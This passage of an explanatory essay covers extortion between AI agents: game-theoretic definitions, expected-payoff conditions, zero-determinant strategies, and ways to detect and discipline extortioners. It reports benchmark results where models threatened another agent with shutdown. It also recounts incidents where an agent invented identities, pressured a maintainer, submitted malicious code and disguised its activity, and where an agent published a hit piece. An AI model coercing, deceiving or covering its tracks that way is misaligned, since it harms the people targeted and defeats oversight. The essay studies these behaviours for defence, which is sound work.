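# Deterring extortion among AI agents by punishment, refusal to deal and reporting

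## What extortion between agents is and what makes it pay

Extortion is gaining a concession by threatening to make another party worse off unless it gives in, when the party making the threat has no rightful claim to the concession. Protection rackets and ransomware are examples. Computer scientists now study extortion because people and companies delegate tasks to AI agents, programs that run on large language models and can buy, book, negotiate and write code with little step-by-step supervision. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) describes trading agents that negotiate on market platforms, and agents that pursue goals for a principal, the person or organisation for which an agent acts. When the agents of two principals deal with each other, one (the extortioner) can back a demand with a threat, and the other (the target) must then choose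 between conceding and risking the harm.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists coercion and extortion among the ways AI systems could cause conflict. Some threats would target people directly, such as a threat to reveal private information extracted by an AI surveillance tool. Others would target AI systems that work for people, which an attacker could hack to limit their resources or their capacity to operate. AI systems are getting better at attacking other systems, and Hammond and colleagues worry mostly that this kind of conflict could become cheaper if defences do not keep pace. It could also become more widespread and perhaps harder to detect. This was a forecast in 2025, based more on capabilities than on recorded cases.

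### Extortion, trade and punishment

Extortion requires more than a conditional threat. A seller who says "twenty or no deal" also makes one, and hard bargaining consists mostly of such threats. *extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), explains the difference with a game tree, a diagram of who can move when. The extortioner moves first, either making a threat or doing nothing, which gives the default outcome. If threatened, the target surrenders or resists. If it resists, the extortioner carries out the threat or drops it.

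Suppose that a rival's agent threatens to swamp a shop's ordering agent with junk orders unless the shop pays 10. The default is worth 0 to both. Surrender gives the rival 10 and the shop −10. Carrying out the threat leaves the rival at −4, because of the effort and computing it takes, and the shop at −15. Dropping the threat returns both to 0. This example meets all the conditions in the post. Surrender is the rival's best outcome and leaves the shop below the default. Carrying out the threat is worse for the rival than dropping it or never having made it. It also leaves the shop below the default, which separates extortion from trade, where a seller who walks away leaves the buyer no worse off than before.

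This suggests a test called the no-interaction baseline, which compares what the target gets after refusing with what it would have had if the other party had never turned up. But people disagree about the default, and *extortion and trade negotiations* gives several examples. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans' default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets' was that countries may station missiles with their allies, as the United States was doing in Turkey. In a pay dispute, the union appeals to the company's long-standing policy of decent pay, and management appeals to the need to make a profit. Two people who will both die unless they trade food for water have a default that neither would choose, which makes it an odd baseline. Agents with ongoing dealings face the same difficulty. Suppose a hosting company's agent threatens to cut off a customer overnight unless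 the customer accepts a tripled fee. A customer that refuses is no worse off than if the host had never existed, but much worse off than it was the week before.

One variant uses commitment instead of a baseline. It defines a demand as extortion if the target would have done better had the other side known in advance that the target would refuse. This definition covers the junk orders, since the rival would not have bothered with them if it had known that. Unfortunately, it also covers any seller who asks 90 and would have taken 60, because a buyer with a firm reputation for refusing 90 would have got the lower price.

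Punishment is even harder to classify. A regulator who threatens to fine a polluter makes a demand, and the fine leaves the polluter worse off than if the regulator had done nothing, so the threat is extortion under the baseline test. The post concedes that many boycotts of the civil rights movement were extortion too, depending on the choice of default, and adds that it is possible to extort someone into treating you fairly. This matters for any defence against extortion, because a target that retaliates to change the extortioner's conduct is also making a conditional threat.

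A prior norm or right settles the easy cases. The polluter had no right to pollute, so the fine is a sanction, a cost imposed for breaking a norm. The shop owed the rival nothing, so the junk orders are extortion. Defining extortion by the lack of a rightful claim relies on this test and so shares its weaknesses. There may be no norm, two norms may conflict, as over Cuba, or the prevailing norm may be unjust. The test is also hard to apply to blackmail over information. A photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them the pictures for a large sum looks like a plain blackmailer. The answer is less clear if the couple strayed into a shot of somebody else and he asks for a fee to suppress it, and it may change again if he deliberately works near places where trysts happen. Taking and selling pictures are ordinary activities, so it is hard to say which norm he breaks,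 or when.

Markets where AI agents trade are new and have few settled norms, so we should expect many such cases there. According to the post, picking a default matters more than picking exactly the right one, since people adjust their expectations once they know it. A marketplace operator could set a default in its rules, for example by fixing how much notice a supplier must give before cutting off a customer.

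### Extortion without a stated threat

An agent may extort another without ever stating a threat. Researchers usually study such cases with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect in each round. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the other gets S, the sucker's payoff. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, and usually also 2R > T + S, so that taking turns exploiting each other yields less than steady cooperation. Common values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

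A best reply is the choice that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. In a single round, defection is the best reply to either choice, so both players get 1 when they could have had 3 by cooperating. Over many rounds, a player can base its choices on what the other did earlier, and the other's best reply may then be to cooperate, even on bad terms.

Suppose the extortioner cooperates in 60 of every 100 rounds as long as the target always cooperates, and defects permanently once the target stops. A target that complies averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 a round, while one that refuses gets about 1 a round in the long run. If the dealings last long enough, complying is the target's best reply, and the extortioner averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 a round. This is implicit extortion, a pattern of rewards and penalties that makes an unequal deal the target's best reply. Its best-known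 form uses zero-determinant (ZD) strategies, which fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs whatever the other player does.

Whether the target gains or loses from the arrangement depends on the disputed choice of default. If the default is mutual defection, worth 1, the target gains 0.8 a round and the extortioner is only a hard bargainer. The target loses 1.2 a round if the default is mutual cooperation, worth 3.

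### When an attempt pays

A threat works when it is credible, meaning that the target believes the extortioner will carry it out. The shop has some reason to doubt this, because once it has refused, swamping it costs the rival 4 and brings in nothing. A rival who considers only the gains and losses still to come would therefore not go ahead. Extortioners need either a way to commit themselves to carrying out the threat or a reputation that is worth spending money on.

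For an extortioner that does carry out its threats, an attempt pays on average when

y·d − (1 − y)·c − q·F − e·V > 0

Here y is the chance that the target pays, d is the demand, and c is the cost of carrying out the threat, which the extortioner bears only if the target refuses. A proven report reaches an enforcement body (a third party, human or automated, that judges reports and imposes sanctions) with probability q, and F is the size of the sanction. Exclusion, in which many agents at once refuse to deal with the extortioner, has probability e, and V is the value of the dealings the extortioner would lose.

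With d = 10, c = 4, y = 0.6 and no enforcement, the extortioner expects to gain 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4, so it will try. The table changes one factor at a time from this base case. Its last column is for a bluffing extortioner, which never carries out the threat, so c drops out of the calculation.

| Case | Carries out its threats | Bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Base: y = 0.6, no enforcement | 4.4 | 6.0 |
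| Fewer targets pay: y = 0.2 | −1.2 | 2.0 |
| Reporting: q = 0.1, F = 50 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| Exclusion: e = 0.25, V = 20 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

The numbers are illustrative and nobody has measured them for AI agents, but some results follow from the form of the condition. Without enforcement, an extortioner that carries out its threats breaks even at y = c/(c + d). With these numbers that is 4/14, or about 0.29, so more than 71 per cent of targets must refuse before extortion becomes unprofitable. Refusal alone cannot make bluffing unprofitable as long as any target pays, because y·d stays above zero. Fewer targets should pay a bluffer after its bluffs are exposed, but only if they can recognise it.

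The condition does not include the harm to the target, which is 15 in the shop example. That harm matters to the extortioner only because a larger threatened harm makes payment more likely. The condition also treats the chances as independent, which is probably too simple. A target that has paid quietly may never report the extortion, so q may be lowest when the extortioner has earned the most.

### What changes when the parties are AI agents

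The condition applies to any agent, but several of its terms may take different values for AI agents. The simplest reason is that anyone who has a software system can easily copy it, as Hammond and colleagues point out. One attempt has an expected gain of 4.4 in the base case, so a thousand copies making the same demand of a thousand targets have an expected gain of 4,400. The copies may also act fast enough to collect their money before an enforcement body has judged the first report. Because many agents are built on the same few models, a demand that works on one target may well work on others like it.

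Commitment by code affects y. According to Hammond and colleagues, an actor commits itself to a course of action by making it impossible or disadvantageous to back out, and the commitment is credible when others believe it. Humans find it difficult to commit credibly because everybody knows they can change their minds. Other agents could in theory read an agent's code and see that it will carry out the threat, even at a loss of 4. A ransomware hacker would also gain from being able to bind itself to restore the victim's data after payment, since victims would have less reason to fear paying for nothing.

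The same power helps targets, who could bind themselves never to pay, much as some states refuse to negotiate with terrorists. Hammond and colleagues therefore call credible commitment "dual-use". They also warn that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a motive to remove themselves from the decision. Their historical example is the Soviet Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", which would have guaranteed a nuclear launch even if the leadership had been incapacitated. If two sides make incompatible commitments of this kind, both may have to carry out threats that neither wanted to. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that much of the theory about credible commitment between AI systems has yet to find practical use.

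Easily replaced identities weaken F and V. A deployer can create and destroy agents easily and remotely, and an agent that drops its name may escape both the fine and the bad reputation. But a serious extortioner that drops its name also loses its reputation for carrying out threats. That reputation takes money to build, because the agent pays c each time somebody refuses, and the agent has to escape punishment while building it.

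### Evidence that agents threaten

In 2026 Brazilek, Chaudhary, Lu and Tidmarsh of CaML (Compassion in Machine Learning) published Manager Coercion Bench, a test of whether AI models threaten other models without being told to. The model under test works in a fictional analytics company and needs a small piece of work from another agent, Atlas, usually played by Claude Haiku 4.5. Only Atlas can do the work, Atlas faces decommissioning if it does not perform, and in every run it politely declines. The model under test can then stop and report the task as done or failed, or it can write to Atlas again, labelling each message with the pressure it applies on a nine-level scale from reframing the task to threatening Atlas's existence. In each set-up, each of six models faced ten office tasks three times, giving 30 conversations per model of at most 12 turns each.

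In the default set-up, where the model is a peer with no authority over Atlas, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 1 of 60. GPT-5.2 went from the middle of the ladder to threats within four turns, while DeepSeek reached a shutdown threat in nearly every conversation and then often went back to asking politely. Authority over Atlas made the first four models more likely to threaten it. When they could not see the ladder, they did so in 109 of 240 conversations as peers and in 166 of 240 as managers.

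That is good evidence of a readiness to threaten, with some qualifications. The rate for peers was 74 per cent with the ladder in view and 45 per cent with it hidden, so the ladder itself may have suggested escalating. DeepSeek's visible reasoning showed that it recognised a test in 10 of 30 conversations under the manager framing, and it tended to reach the top rung in those. Under the peer framing it recognised a test in only 4 of 30, yet its escalation stayed near the maximum, so awareness of the test cannot fully explain the escalation. A larger qualification is that coercion is not always extortion, and a colleague who asks for a routine piece of work arguably has a claim to it. Atlas also never gave in, so the threats never gained anything, and the test did not measure y or whether these models would threaten more if threats worked. CaML has since added newer models to its public leaderboard,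 so the split between developers describes the six models in the study and may not hold for their successors.

Cases outside fictional office scenarios are fewer and less clear-cut. In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Incident Report*, which describes cybersecurity tests in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran 122 attempts with seven models, gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code,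 but the maintainer refused. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

AISI's account includes pressure, deception and a concession the agent had no claim to, but no stated threat of harm, so it falls short of extortion. The worry about F and V rests on agents treating identities as disposable, and the account does show an agent doing this outside any simulation. Faulty instructions explain only part of the behaviour. In some runs they led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, but in others the agent had what it needed and behaved the same way.

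In August, AISI could not say whether the agent knew that the people were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers, though the rate of attack varies widely. In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

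A case from February 2026 comes closer to extortion and happened outside any test. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library, closed a code submission from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published an attack on the maintainer's character. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the maintainer's own account, describes this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The case involved a demand, a refusal and a harm, but the agent gave no warning first. Its operator later came forward. How much the case shows about agents acting on their own depends on how far the operator steered the attack.

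## How a target disciplines an extortioner in repeated dealings

A target that expects to deal with the extortioner again can try to discipline it by refusing to give in. The refusal causes both of them a loss, which gives the extortioner a reason to offer better terms. The target takes its loss first and may never recover it, so whether disciplining is worthwhile depends largely on the size of that loss and the chance that the extortioner will reform. Researchers have calculated the losses most precisely for implicit extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the target has to work out the terms from the other player's moves.

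### How a player with a one-round memory extorts

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found extortion strategies that depend only on the last round. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round.

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had people play against computer programs that played strategies of this kind. They used the common payoffs, scaled to T = 50, R = 30, P = 10 and S = 0 cents.

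The "strong extortioner" defects in the first round and after any round in which the target defected. It cooperates with probability 0.692 after a round in which both players cooperated, and with probability 0.538 after a round in which it defected and the target cooperated.

After both have defected, the program never cooperates first, so the target has to cooperate alone and earn nothing that round. The program then cooperates with a probability of about 54 per cent. If the target keeps cooperating, the program cooperates in some rounds and exploits it in others. The share of rounds in which the program cooperates, c, satisfies c = 0.692c + 0.538(1 − c), which gives c = 0.636. The target averages 0.636 × 30 = 19.1 cents a round, and the program averages 0.636 × 30 + 0.364 × 50 = 37.3 cents. If the target always defects, so does the program, and both get 10 cents a round.

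The next table shows why no mixture of the two moves can earn the target more than 19.1 cents. A player's surplus here is what it earns above the 10 cents from mutual defection. The last column compares the extortioner's chance of cooperating in the next round with its move in the previous round, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0.

| Last round | Extortioner's surplus (cents) | Target's surplus (cents) | Extortioner's surplus minus 3 × target's | Change in extortioner's cooperation |
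|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 20 | 20 | −40 | 0.692 − 1 = −0.308 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −10 | 40 | −130 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Only the target cooperated | 40 | −10 | 70 | 0.538 − 0 = 0.538 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

In every row, the last number is the one before it divided by 130. Over a long game the changes in the last column must average out to zero, because nobody's rate of cooperation can go on rising or falling for ever. The numbers in the fourth column must therefore average out to zero as well. The target's moves affect how often each row comes up, but they cannot affect this average. In the long run, then,

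s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

where s_X and s_Y are the average payoffs of extortioner and target, P is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor, here 3. For every cent of surplus that the target earns, the extortioner earns three. Press and Dyson proved the relation by choosing the four probabilities so that a certain determinant becomes zero, which explains the name "zero-determinant strategy". Dividing by more than 130 would give another workable strategy with the same factor, only slower to change what it is doing.

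The relation also explains why full cooperation is the target's best reply. The target always gets a quarter of the joint surplus, so it does best when that surplus is largest, and Press and Dyson show that this happens when the target cooperates in every round. They also prove that the target cannot escape the relation by using a longer memory or by switching strategies quickly. As long as the extortioner's strategy stays fixed, the relation holds even for an AI agent that has kept the full transcript of their dealings.

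A learning algorithm that looks only at its own payoff will therefore tend to drift into compliance. Press and Dyson simulated a learner that took small steps towards a higher payoff while playing an extortioner with a factor of 5. In all ten versions they tried, the learner ended up giving the extortioner the maximum, which in the payoffs used here is 39.4 cents to the learner's 15.9. They have no proof that this always happens, but they saw no exception in a much larger set of runs.

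### What punishment costs and when it pays back

Press and Dyson contrast this kind of learner with a player that has a "theory of mind", meaning it believes the extortioner may change its strategy in response to resistance. For such a player the game becomes an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both worse off. Refusing makes sense only if it might bring a better offer, which it cannot do if the extortioner has fixed its strategy.

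Under the payoffs above, a target that switches from full cooperation to full defection loses 9.1 cents a round and costs the strong extortioner 27.3 cents. If the extortioner then switches to mutual cooperation, the target earns 30 cents a round, 10.9 more than it got by complying. About 0.83 rounds of mutual cooperation (9.1/10.9) therefore make up for the target's loss from one round of punishment.

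Other extortion factors give different results. With these payoffs, each round of punishment takes 5/(3(χ − 1)) rounds of mutual cooperation to repay.

| Extortion factor | Extortioner gets if target complies (cents) | Target gets if it complies (cents) | Extortioner's loss per round of punishment | Target's loss per round of punishment | Fair rounds that repay it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33.1 | 25.4 | 23.1 | 15.4 | 3.33 |
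| 2 | 35.0 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 37.3 | 19.1 | 27.3 | 9.1 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 39.4 | 15.9 | 29.4 | 5.9 | 0.42 |

Greedy extortioners are the easiest to discipline because they leave the target little to lose, and their own loss equals the target's loss multiplied by the extortion factor. As the factor rises, the target's reward for complying shrinks towards zero, which limits how much an extortioner can usefully demand. Mild extortioners are harder to discipline. At a factor of 1.5, the target gives up 15.4 cents a round to win an improvement of only 4.6 cents, so discipline is worthwhile only if the target will deal with the same partner for a fairly long time.

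All this assumes that the extortioner reforms. Suppose that 60 rounds remain, and that the target punishes for k of them, then goes back to complying if the extortioner has not changed. Against a factor of 3, punishment leaves the target better off on average if the chance of reform is greater than 0.83k/(60 − k). That is about 17 per cent for ten rounds of punishment and 42 per cent for twenty. The calculation is rough, since it treats the extortioner as giving way either completely or not at all, but it shows that the target should be quite confident of reform before starting a long punishment late in a relationship.

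Besides complying or defecting in every round, a target can use another kind of zero-determinant strategy, which fixes the other player's average payoff anywhere between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, whatever that player does. Press suggested a use for these strategies in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent"* (2012), an online discussion. Two players who both know the strategies could agree to hold each other's payoff at the mutual-cooperation level. If one player's payoff fell, that player could lower the other's by the same amount for the same length of time and then restore it. A cheat would gain nothing, because neither player controls its own payoff. The scheme makes punishment proportionate, but it requires both players to understand the strategies and know each other's payoffs.

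### Sixty students against four programs

People behave as if they were fairly willing to pay for this kind of punishment. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski compared extortionate strategies with generous ones, both of which are zero-determinant strategies. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) describes such a strategy by its baseline payoff, which is what it earns against a copy of itself, and its slope, which is one divided by the extortion factor. An extortioner's baseline is the payoff for mutual defection, so two extortioners get 10 cents each. A generous strategy's baseline is the payoff for mutual cooperation, which is 30 cents. With a slope of one third, it falls three cents below 30 for every cent that its partner falls below 30, so it never earns more than its partner.

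The 2014 experiment used four programs, a strong and a mild version of each type, with slopes of one third and two thirds. Sixty first-year biology students at Kiel and Hamburg played 60 rounds each. They sat behind partitions and did not know how long the game would last. The instructions did not specify whether the opponent was a computer or another student. In every condition, a student would have earned the most money by cooperating in every round.

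Students cooperated in 67.7 per cent of rounds against the generous programs and 34.2 per cent against the extortioners. The gap widened during the game. Cooperation with generous programs rose from 53.0 per cent in the first ten rounds to 76.0 per cent in the last ten, while cooperation with extortioners rose from 30.3 to 39.7 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. A third of the students facing extortioners never cooperated in the last ten rounds, compared with one in 30 of those facing generous programs.

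Each extortioner still earned more than its human partners on average, as the mathematics requires. But the strong one made 19.2 cents a round, about half of the 37.3 it would have made from compliant students, and the mild one made 20.8. The generous programs made 23.5 and 23.7. Resisting also reduced the students' earnings. Those facing the strong extortioner averaged under 13 cents a round when they could have made 19, and took home an average of €17.65, including a €10 fee for turning up.

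Hilbe and colleagues also used the game results to measure how much punishment cost each side. Against the strong extortioner, a student who cooperated ten percentage points less often lost 1.1 cents a round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. The resulting fine-to-cost ratio of about 2.6 is close to the 3 that theory predicts. They note that it is also close to the ratios experimenters typically use when they give people an explicit option to pay to punish someone.

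### Punishment or slow learning?

It is less clear whether the students meant to punish anyone. They may have failed to discover in 60 rounds that cooperation paid, since the programs played partly at random and their rules were hard to guess. Hilbe and colleagues reply that the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating, yet students learned to cooperate with them. The payoffs support this reply, since the rewards for full cooperation were, if anything, slightly larger with the extortioners. By always cooperating instead of always defecting, a student gained 9.1 cents a round from the strong extortioner and 7.7 from the strong generous program. The gains were 15.4 cents from the mild extortioner and 14.3 from the mild generous program.

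Cooperation is harder to learn against an extortioner than against a generous program, even though the rewards at the end are equal. The generous programs open with cooperation and never break off mutual cooperation, so a student who copies the partner's last move gets 30 cents from the start. The same student ends up in permanent mutual defection with an extortioner, which opens with defection and never cooperates after both have defected. To get out, the student has to cooperate alone, perhaps several times, for no immediate return. The students mostly copied the program, cooperating 81.1 per cent of the time after it had cooperated and 22.0 per cent of the time otherwise. A habit of reciprocity would explain much of the result even if the students had no wish to make the extortioner suffer.

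In a questionnaire after the game, more than half of the participants said that concern for equality had affected their decisions. With a generous partner, the fair choice was also the profitable one, but the most profitable reply to an extortioner produced the most unequal result. People's explanations of their own behaviour are weak evidence of motive, though, especially once the game is over.

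In a later experiment, reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou, Lien and colleagues (2016) ran much the same contest for longer and told people that they were playing a computer. After some learning, people cooperated with extortionate and generous programs at similar rates. Extortion then earned more than generosity, and over half of the extortionate programs ended up averaging more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. The longer game may have given slow learners enough time to start cooperating, or people who would punish a human extortioner may have seen no point in punishing a computer. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that changes only the length of the game or only what people know about their opponent.

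This difference matters when designing an agent, because a patient extortioner can outwait a target that resists out of confusion. That target will stop resisting once it understands its payoffs, whereas one with a settled policy of resistance will keep resisting.

The 2014 experiment cannot show how often an extortioner that is able to change would do so when punished, because the students played against a fixed program. Its four probabilities stayed the same however long a student held out, so the punishment brought the student nothing in return. The experiment is still good evidence of how much people lose by resisting and how willing they are to bear that loss.

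Language models appear to have some of the dispositions needed to discipline an extortioner. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports a tournament in which agents built on language models played the repeated game against 240 well-known strategies. The agents scored as well as the best of these strategies, and sometimes better. They were "provocable", meaning that they answered defection with defection, but they were also generous and adapted quickly when an opponent changed its strategy mid-game. Quick adaptation helps an agent reward an extortioner that reforms, but it might also lead the agent to give in sooner to one that persists, so provocability alone does not guarantee resistance.

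### Making fairness the extortioner's best reply

Press and Dyson kept the extortioner fixed and let the target adapt. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) instead fixed the target's strategy and let the extortioner adjust the extortion factor to increase its own payoff. They call a target's strategy "unbending" if the extortioner's payoff falls whenever it raises the factor. The extortioner then does best by lowering the factor towards 1, where both players earn the same.

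Chen and Fu add that an unbending strategy must stop an extortioner from gaining by adjusting how sharply it reacts from round to round (the choice of divisor in the first table). Against some targets, this adjustment can raise the extortioner's payoff even if the factor stays the same.

The strong generous program from the 2014 experiment has both properties. When it meets an extortioner, each side enforces its own linear relation, and only one pair of average payoffs satisfies both. With P = 10 and R = 30 cents, an extortioner with factor χ that faces a generous player with factor g gets

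s_X = [P(χ − 1) + Rχ(g − 1)] / (χg − 1)

If both factors are 3, the extortioner gets 25 cents and the target gets 15. The extortioner's strategy makes its surplus above 10 cents three times the target's (15 cents against 5). The target's generous strategy makes its own shortfall below 30 cents three times the extortioner's (also 15 cents against 5). The next table applies the formula to other factors and compares the results with those for two simpler targets.

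| Extortion factor | Extortioner's payoff when target always cooperates (cents) | When target is strongly generous | When target always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.5 | 33.1 | 27.1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 35.0 | 26.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 37.3 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 39.4 | 24.3 | 10.0 |

A compliant target teaches the extortioner to demand more, while a generous one teaches it to demand less. A target that always defects does the most damage, but an extortioner that experiments with its factor earns 10 cents whatever it tries, so it never finds out that fairness would pay. Constant defection can discipline an extortioner that reasons about why the target is refusing, but one that learns by trial and error needs a penalty that shrinks as its demands do.

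The generous reply also costs the target less. At a factor of 3, the target gets 15 cents a round instead of the 19.1 it would get by complying, so it loses 4.1 cents and the extortioner loses 12.3. But this reply gives the extortioner less incentive to become fair, since doing so would raise its payoff by only 5 cents a round, from 25 to 30.

A target that is generous in this sense still often defects after the extortioner has defected. Chen and Fu show that every zero-determinant strategy with a baseline above mutual defection is unbending, as are some strategies of other kinds. One of these, found by an optimisation algorithm, always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after exploiting its partner. It cooperates about 52 per cent of the time after its partner has exploited it, and 12 per cent of the time after mutual defection. Against an extortioner with a factor of 2, it gets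 15 cents and holds the extortioner to 20, compared with 22.5 and 35 if it had complied. Tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move, is a borderline case. It ties with any extortioner at 10 cents and does not reward an extortioner for partial improvement.

Whether an extortioner outscores its target depends on the payoffs. Chen and Fu found that an extortioner can do worse than its target if one-sided defection gives the two players a lower combined payoff than mutual defection (T + S < 2P). In such games, even win-stay, lose-shift, a simple rule that repeats a move after a good result and switches after a bad one, beats every extortionate zero-determinant strategy. An agent planning to use one of these strategies should therefore know roughly what each outcome is worth to both sides.

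Chen and Fu simulated a game in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives its partner 4. One player learned while the other kept to an unbending strategy. The learner could choose any strategy that responds only to its partner's last move, including many that are not extortionate. Against unbending zero-determinant strategies, the learner always ended up fully cooperative. In the family that contains the optimised strategy, some members always led the learner to cooperate, while others left it defecting permanently if it started out uncooperative.

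When both players learned, the outcome depended partly on who adapted faster. An unbending player that adapts quickly to its own payoff becomes more like the compliant target of Press and Dyson, since giving in always brings it some immediate gain. Chen and Fu report that it can still enforce fairness at high learning rates if it stays partly unbending. They also simulated a population of 100 players in which more successful strategies spread. Unbending strategies became common, and extortionate ones almost vanished when success strongly affected who was copied. In a population of two, extortion beats the optimised strategy because the extortioner earns more than its only rival.

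As that last result suggests, the whole approach assumes that the extortioner wants a high payoff for itself. An extortioner that wants to finish ahead of its partner loses that lead by becoming fair. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) found that human extortioners held out when they were rewarded for finishing ahead. The simulations also don't let either side walk away. Chen and Fu themselves doubt that people could always recognise extortion in time to respond, or would keep resisting when giving in earned them more.

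### Detecting extortion from a record of play

A target can identify an implicit extortioner by how it responds to different outcomes. No single move is enough, because the extortioner cooperates often and defects irregularly. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that needs only both players' moves and the game's payoffs.

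The target goes through the record and counts how often the partner cooperated after each of the four outcomes. Call these frequencies p1 (after mutual cooperation), p2 (after the partner cooperated alone), p3 (after the partner exploited the target) and p4 (after mutual defection). With the usual payoffs, a perfect extortioner satisfies three conditions:

- p4 = 0
- p2 + p3 < 1
- p1 = (2(p2 + p3) + 1)/3

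The strong extortioner passes, since (2 × 0.538 + 1)/3 is 0.692.

Real records rarely satisfy the equations exactly, because the partner's moves are partly random. Knight and colleagues therefore use least squares to find the linear relation closest to the observed frequencies. The fit gives an estimated extortion factor and an error, which is the sum of the squared differences that remain. A factor above 1 with a small error is grounds for suspicion.

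They give a record of 20 rounds between an extortioner with a factor of 2 and a player that alternates between cooperating and defecting. The extortioner's true probabilities of cooperating are 0.889, 0.5, 0.333 and 0. The observed frequencies are 1, 0.2, 0.375 and 0, which fail the exact conditions. The fitted factor is still 1.94, with an error of 0.04, whereas a player that always cooperates gets a factor of 0.06 with an error of 1.24. The close fit is lucky, because the record contains only two cases of mutual cooperation from which to estimate p1. In games of 2,000 rounds, each repeated 60 times, Knight and colleagues recovered the factors of the extortionate programs almost exactly. Some strategies could be identified after about ten rounds, but others could take far longer to identify with confidence.

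The record of a target that has never defected contains no information about p2 or p4, which show whether the partner penalises defection. From such a record, the strong extortioner looks much like an unreliable partner that cooperates at random in 64 per cent of rounds whatever the target does. Yet the target does best by cooperating fully with the extortioner but by defecting against the random partner, which does not react to defection. Knight and colleagues fill in the missing values with the partner's overall rate of cooperation, and mention that a noisy environment would also help by producing the missing cases. The target could also gather evidence by defecting occasionally and watching the response, but this would mildly punish the partner before the target knows whether punishment is due.

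The test can also flag a partner that is not trying to extort. Consider a partner that means to copy the target's last move but fails to cooperate one time in ten, perhaps because some of its deliveries go missing. Its frequencies are 0.9, 0, 0.9 and 0, which give a factor of 1.24 and an error close to zero. Joss, a strategy in the tournament run by Knight and colleagues, plays exactly like this. An unreliable reciprocator plays the same way as a mild extortioner, so more data from the game will not distinguish them. When the factor is this low, a target that punishes needs about seven fair rounds to make up for each round of defection, so a cautious agent would probably ask for an explanation first.

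Training can give an agent the same ability without an explicit test. In a tournament of 204 strategies, three extortionate programs each outscored their opponents in about 85 per cent of matches or more, yet finished 200th, 201st and 202nd on total score, largely because so many of their games fell into mutual defection. Most of the top strategies had been trained by algorithms to earn high scores. These cooperated with one another and resisted extortion, but they also behaved extortionately towards weaker opponents. Training an agent for payoff alone may therefore teach it both to resist extortion and to extort partners that do not resist.

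## When extortioners give way and when they hold out

Disciplining an extortioner costs both sides money until one of them gives way. Each side's choice to hold out or give way should depend on how long it expects the other to last.

Suppose n rounds remain, and the target will defect for k of them and then comply for the rest. With the payoffs used above, an extortioner with a factor of 3 gets 10k + 37.3(n − k) cents by waiting, or 30n by switching to mutual cooperation at once. Waiting earns more if k is less than about 27 per cent of n, which is 16 rounds out of 60. The threshold is 13 per cent for a factor of 1.5 and 32 per cent for a factor of 5. Punishing greedy extortioners costs the target little, but they have the most to gain by waiting for the punishment to end.

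Some extortioners also care about finishing ahead. Suppose one would win a prize of B cents for finishing ahead but lose it by becoming fair. In a game of n rounds, it earns more by waiting out k rounds of punishment than by becoming fair as long as k < (7.3n + B)/27.3. With 49 rounds and no prize, the limit is 13 rounds of punishment. A prize of €10 raises it to about 50, which is longer than the game.

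### A bonus for finishing ahead

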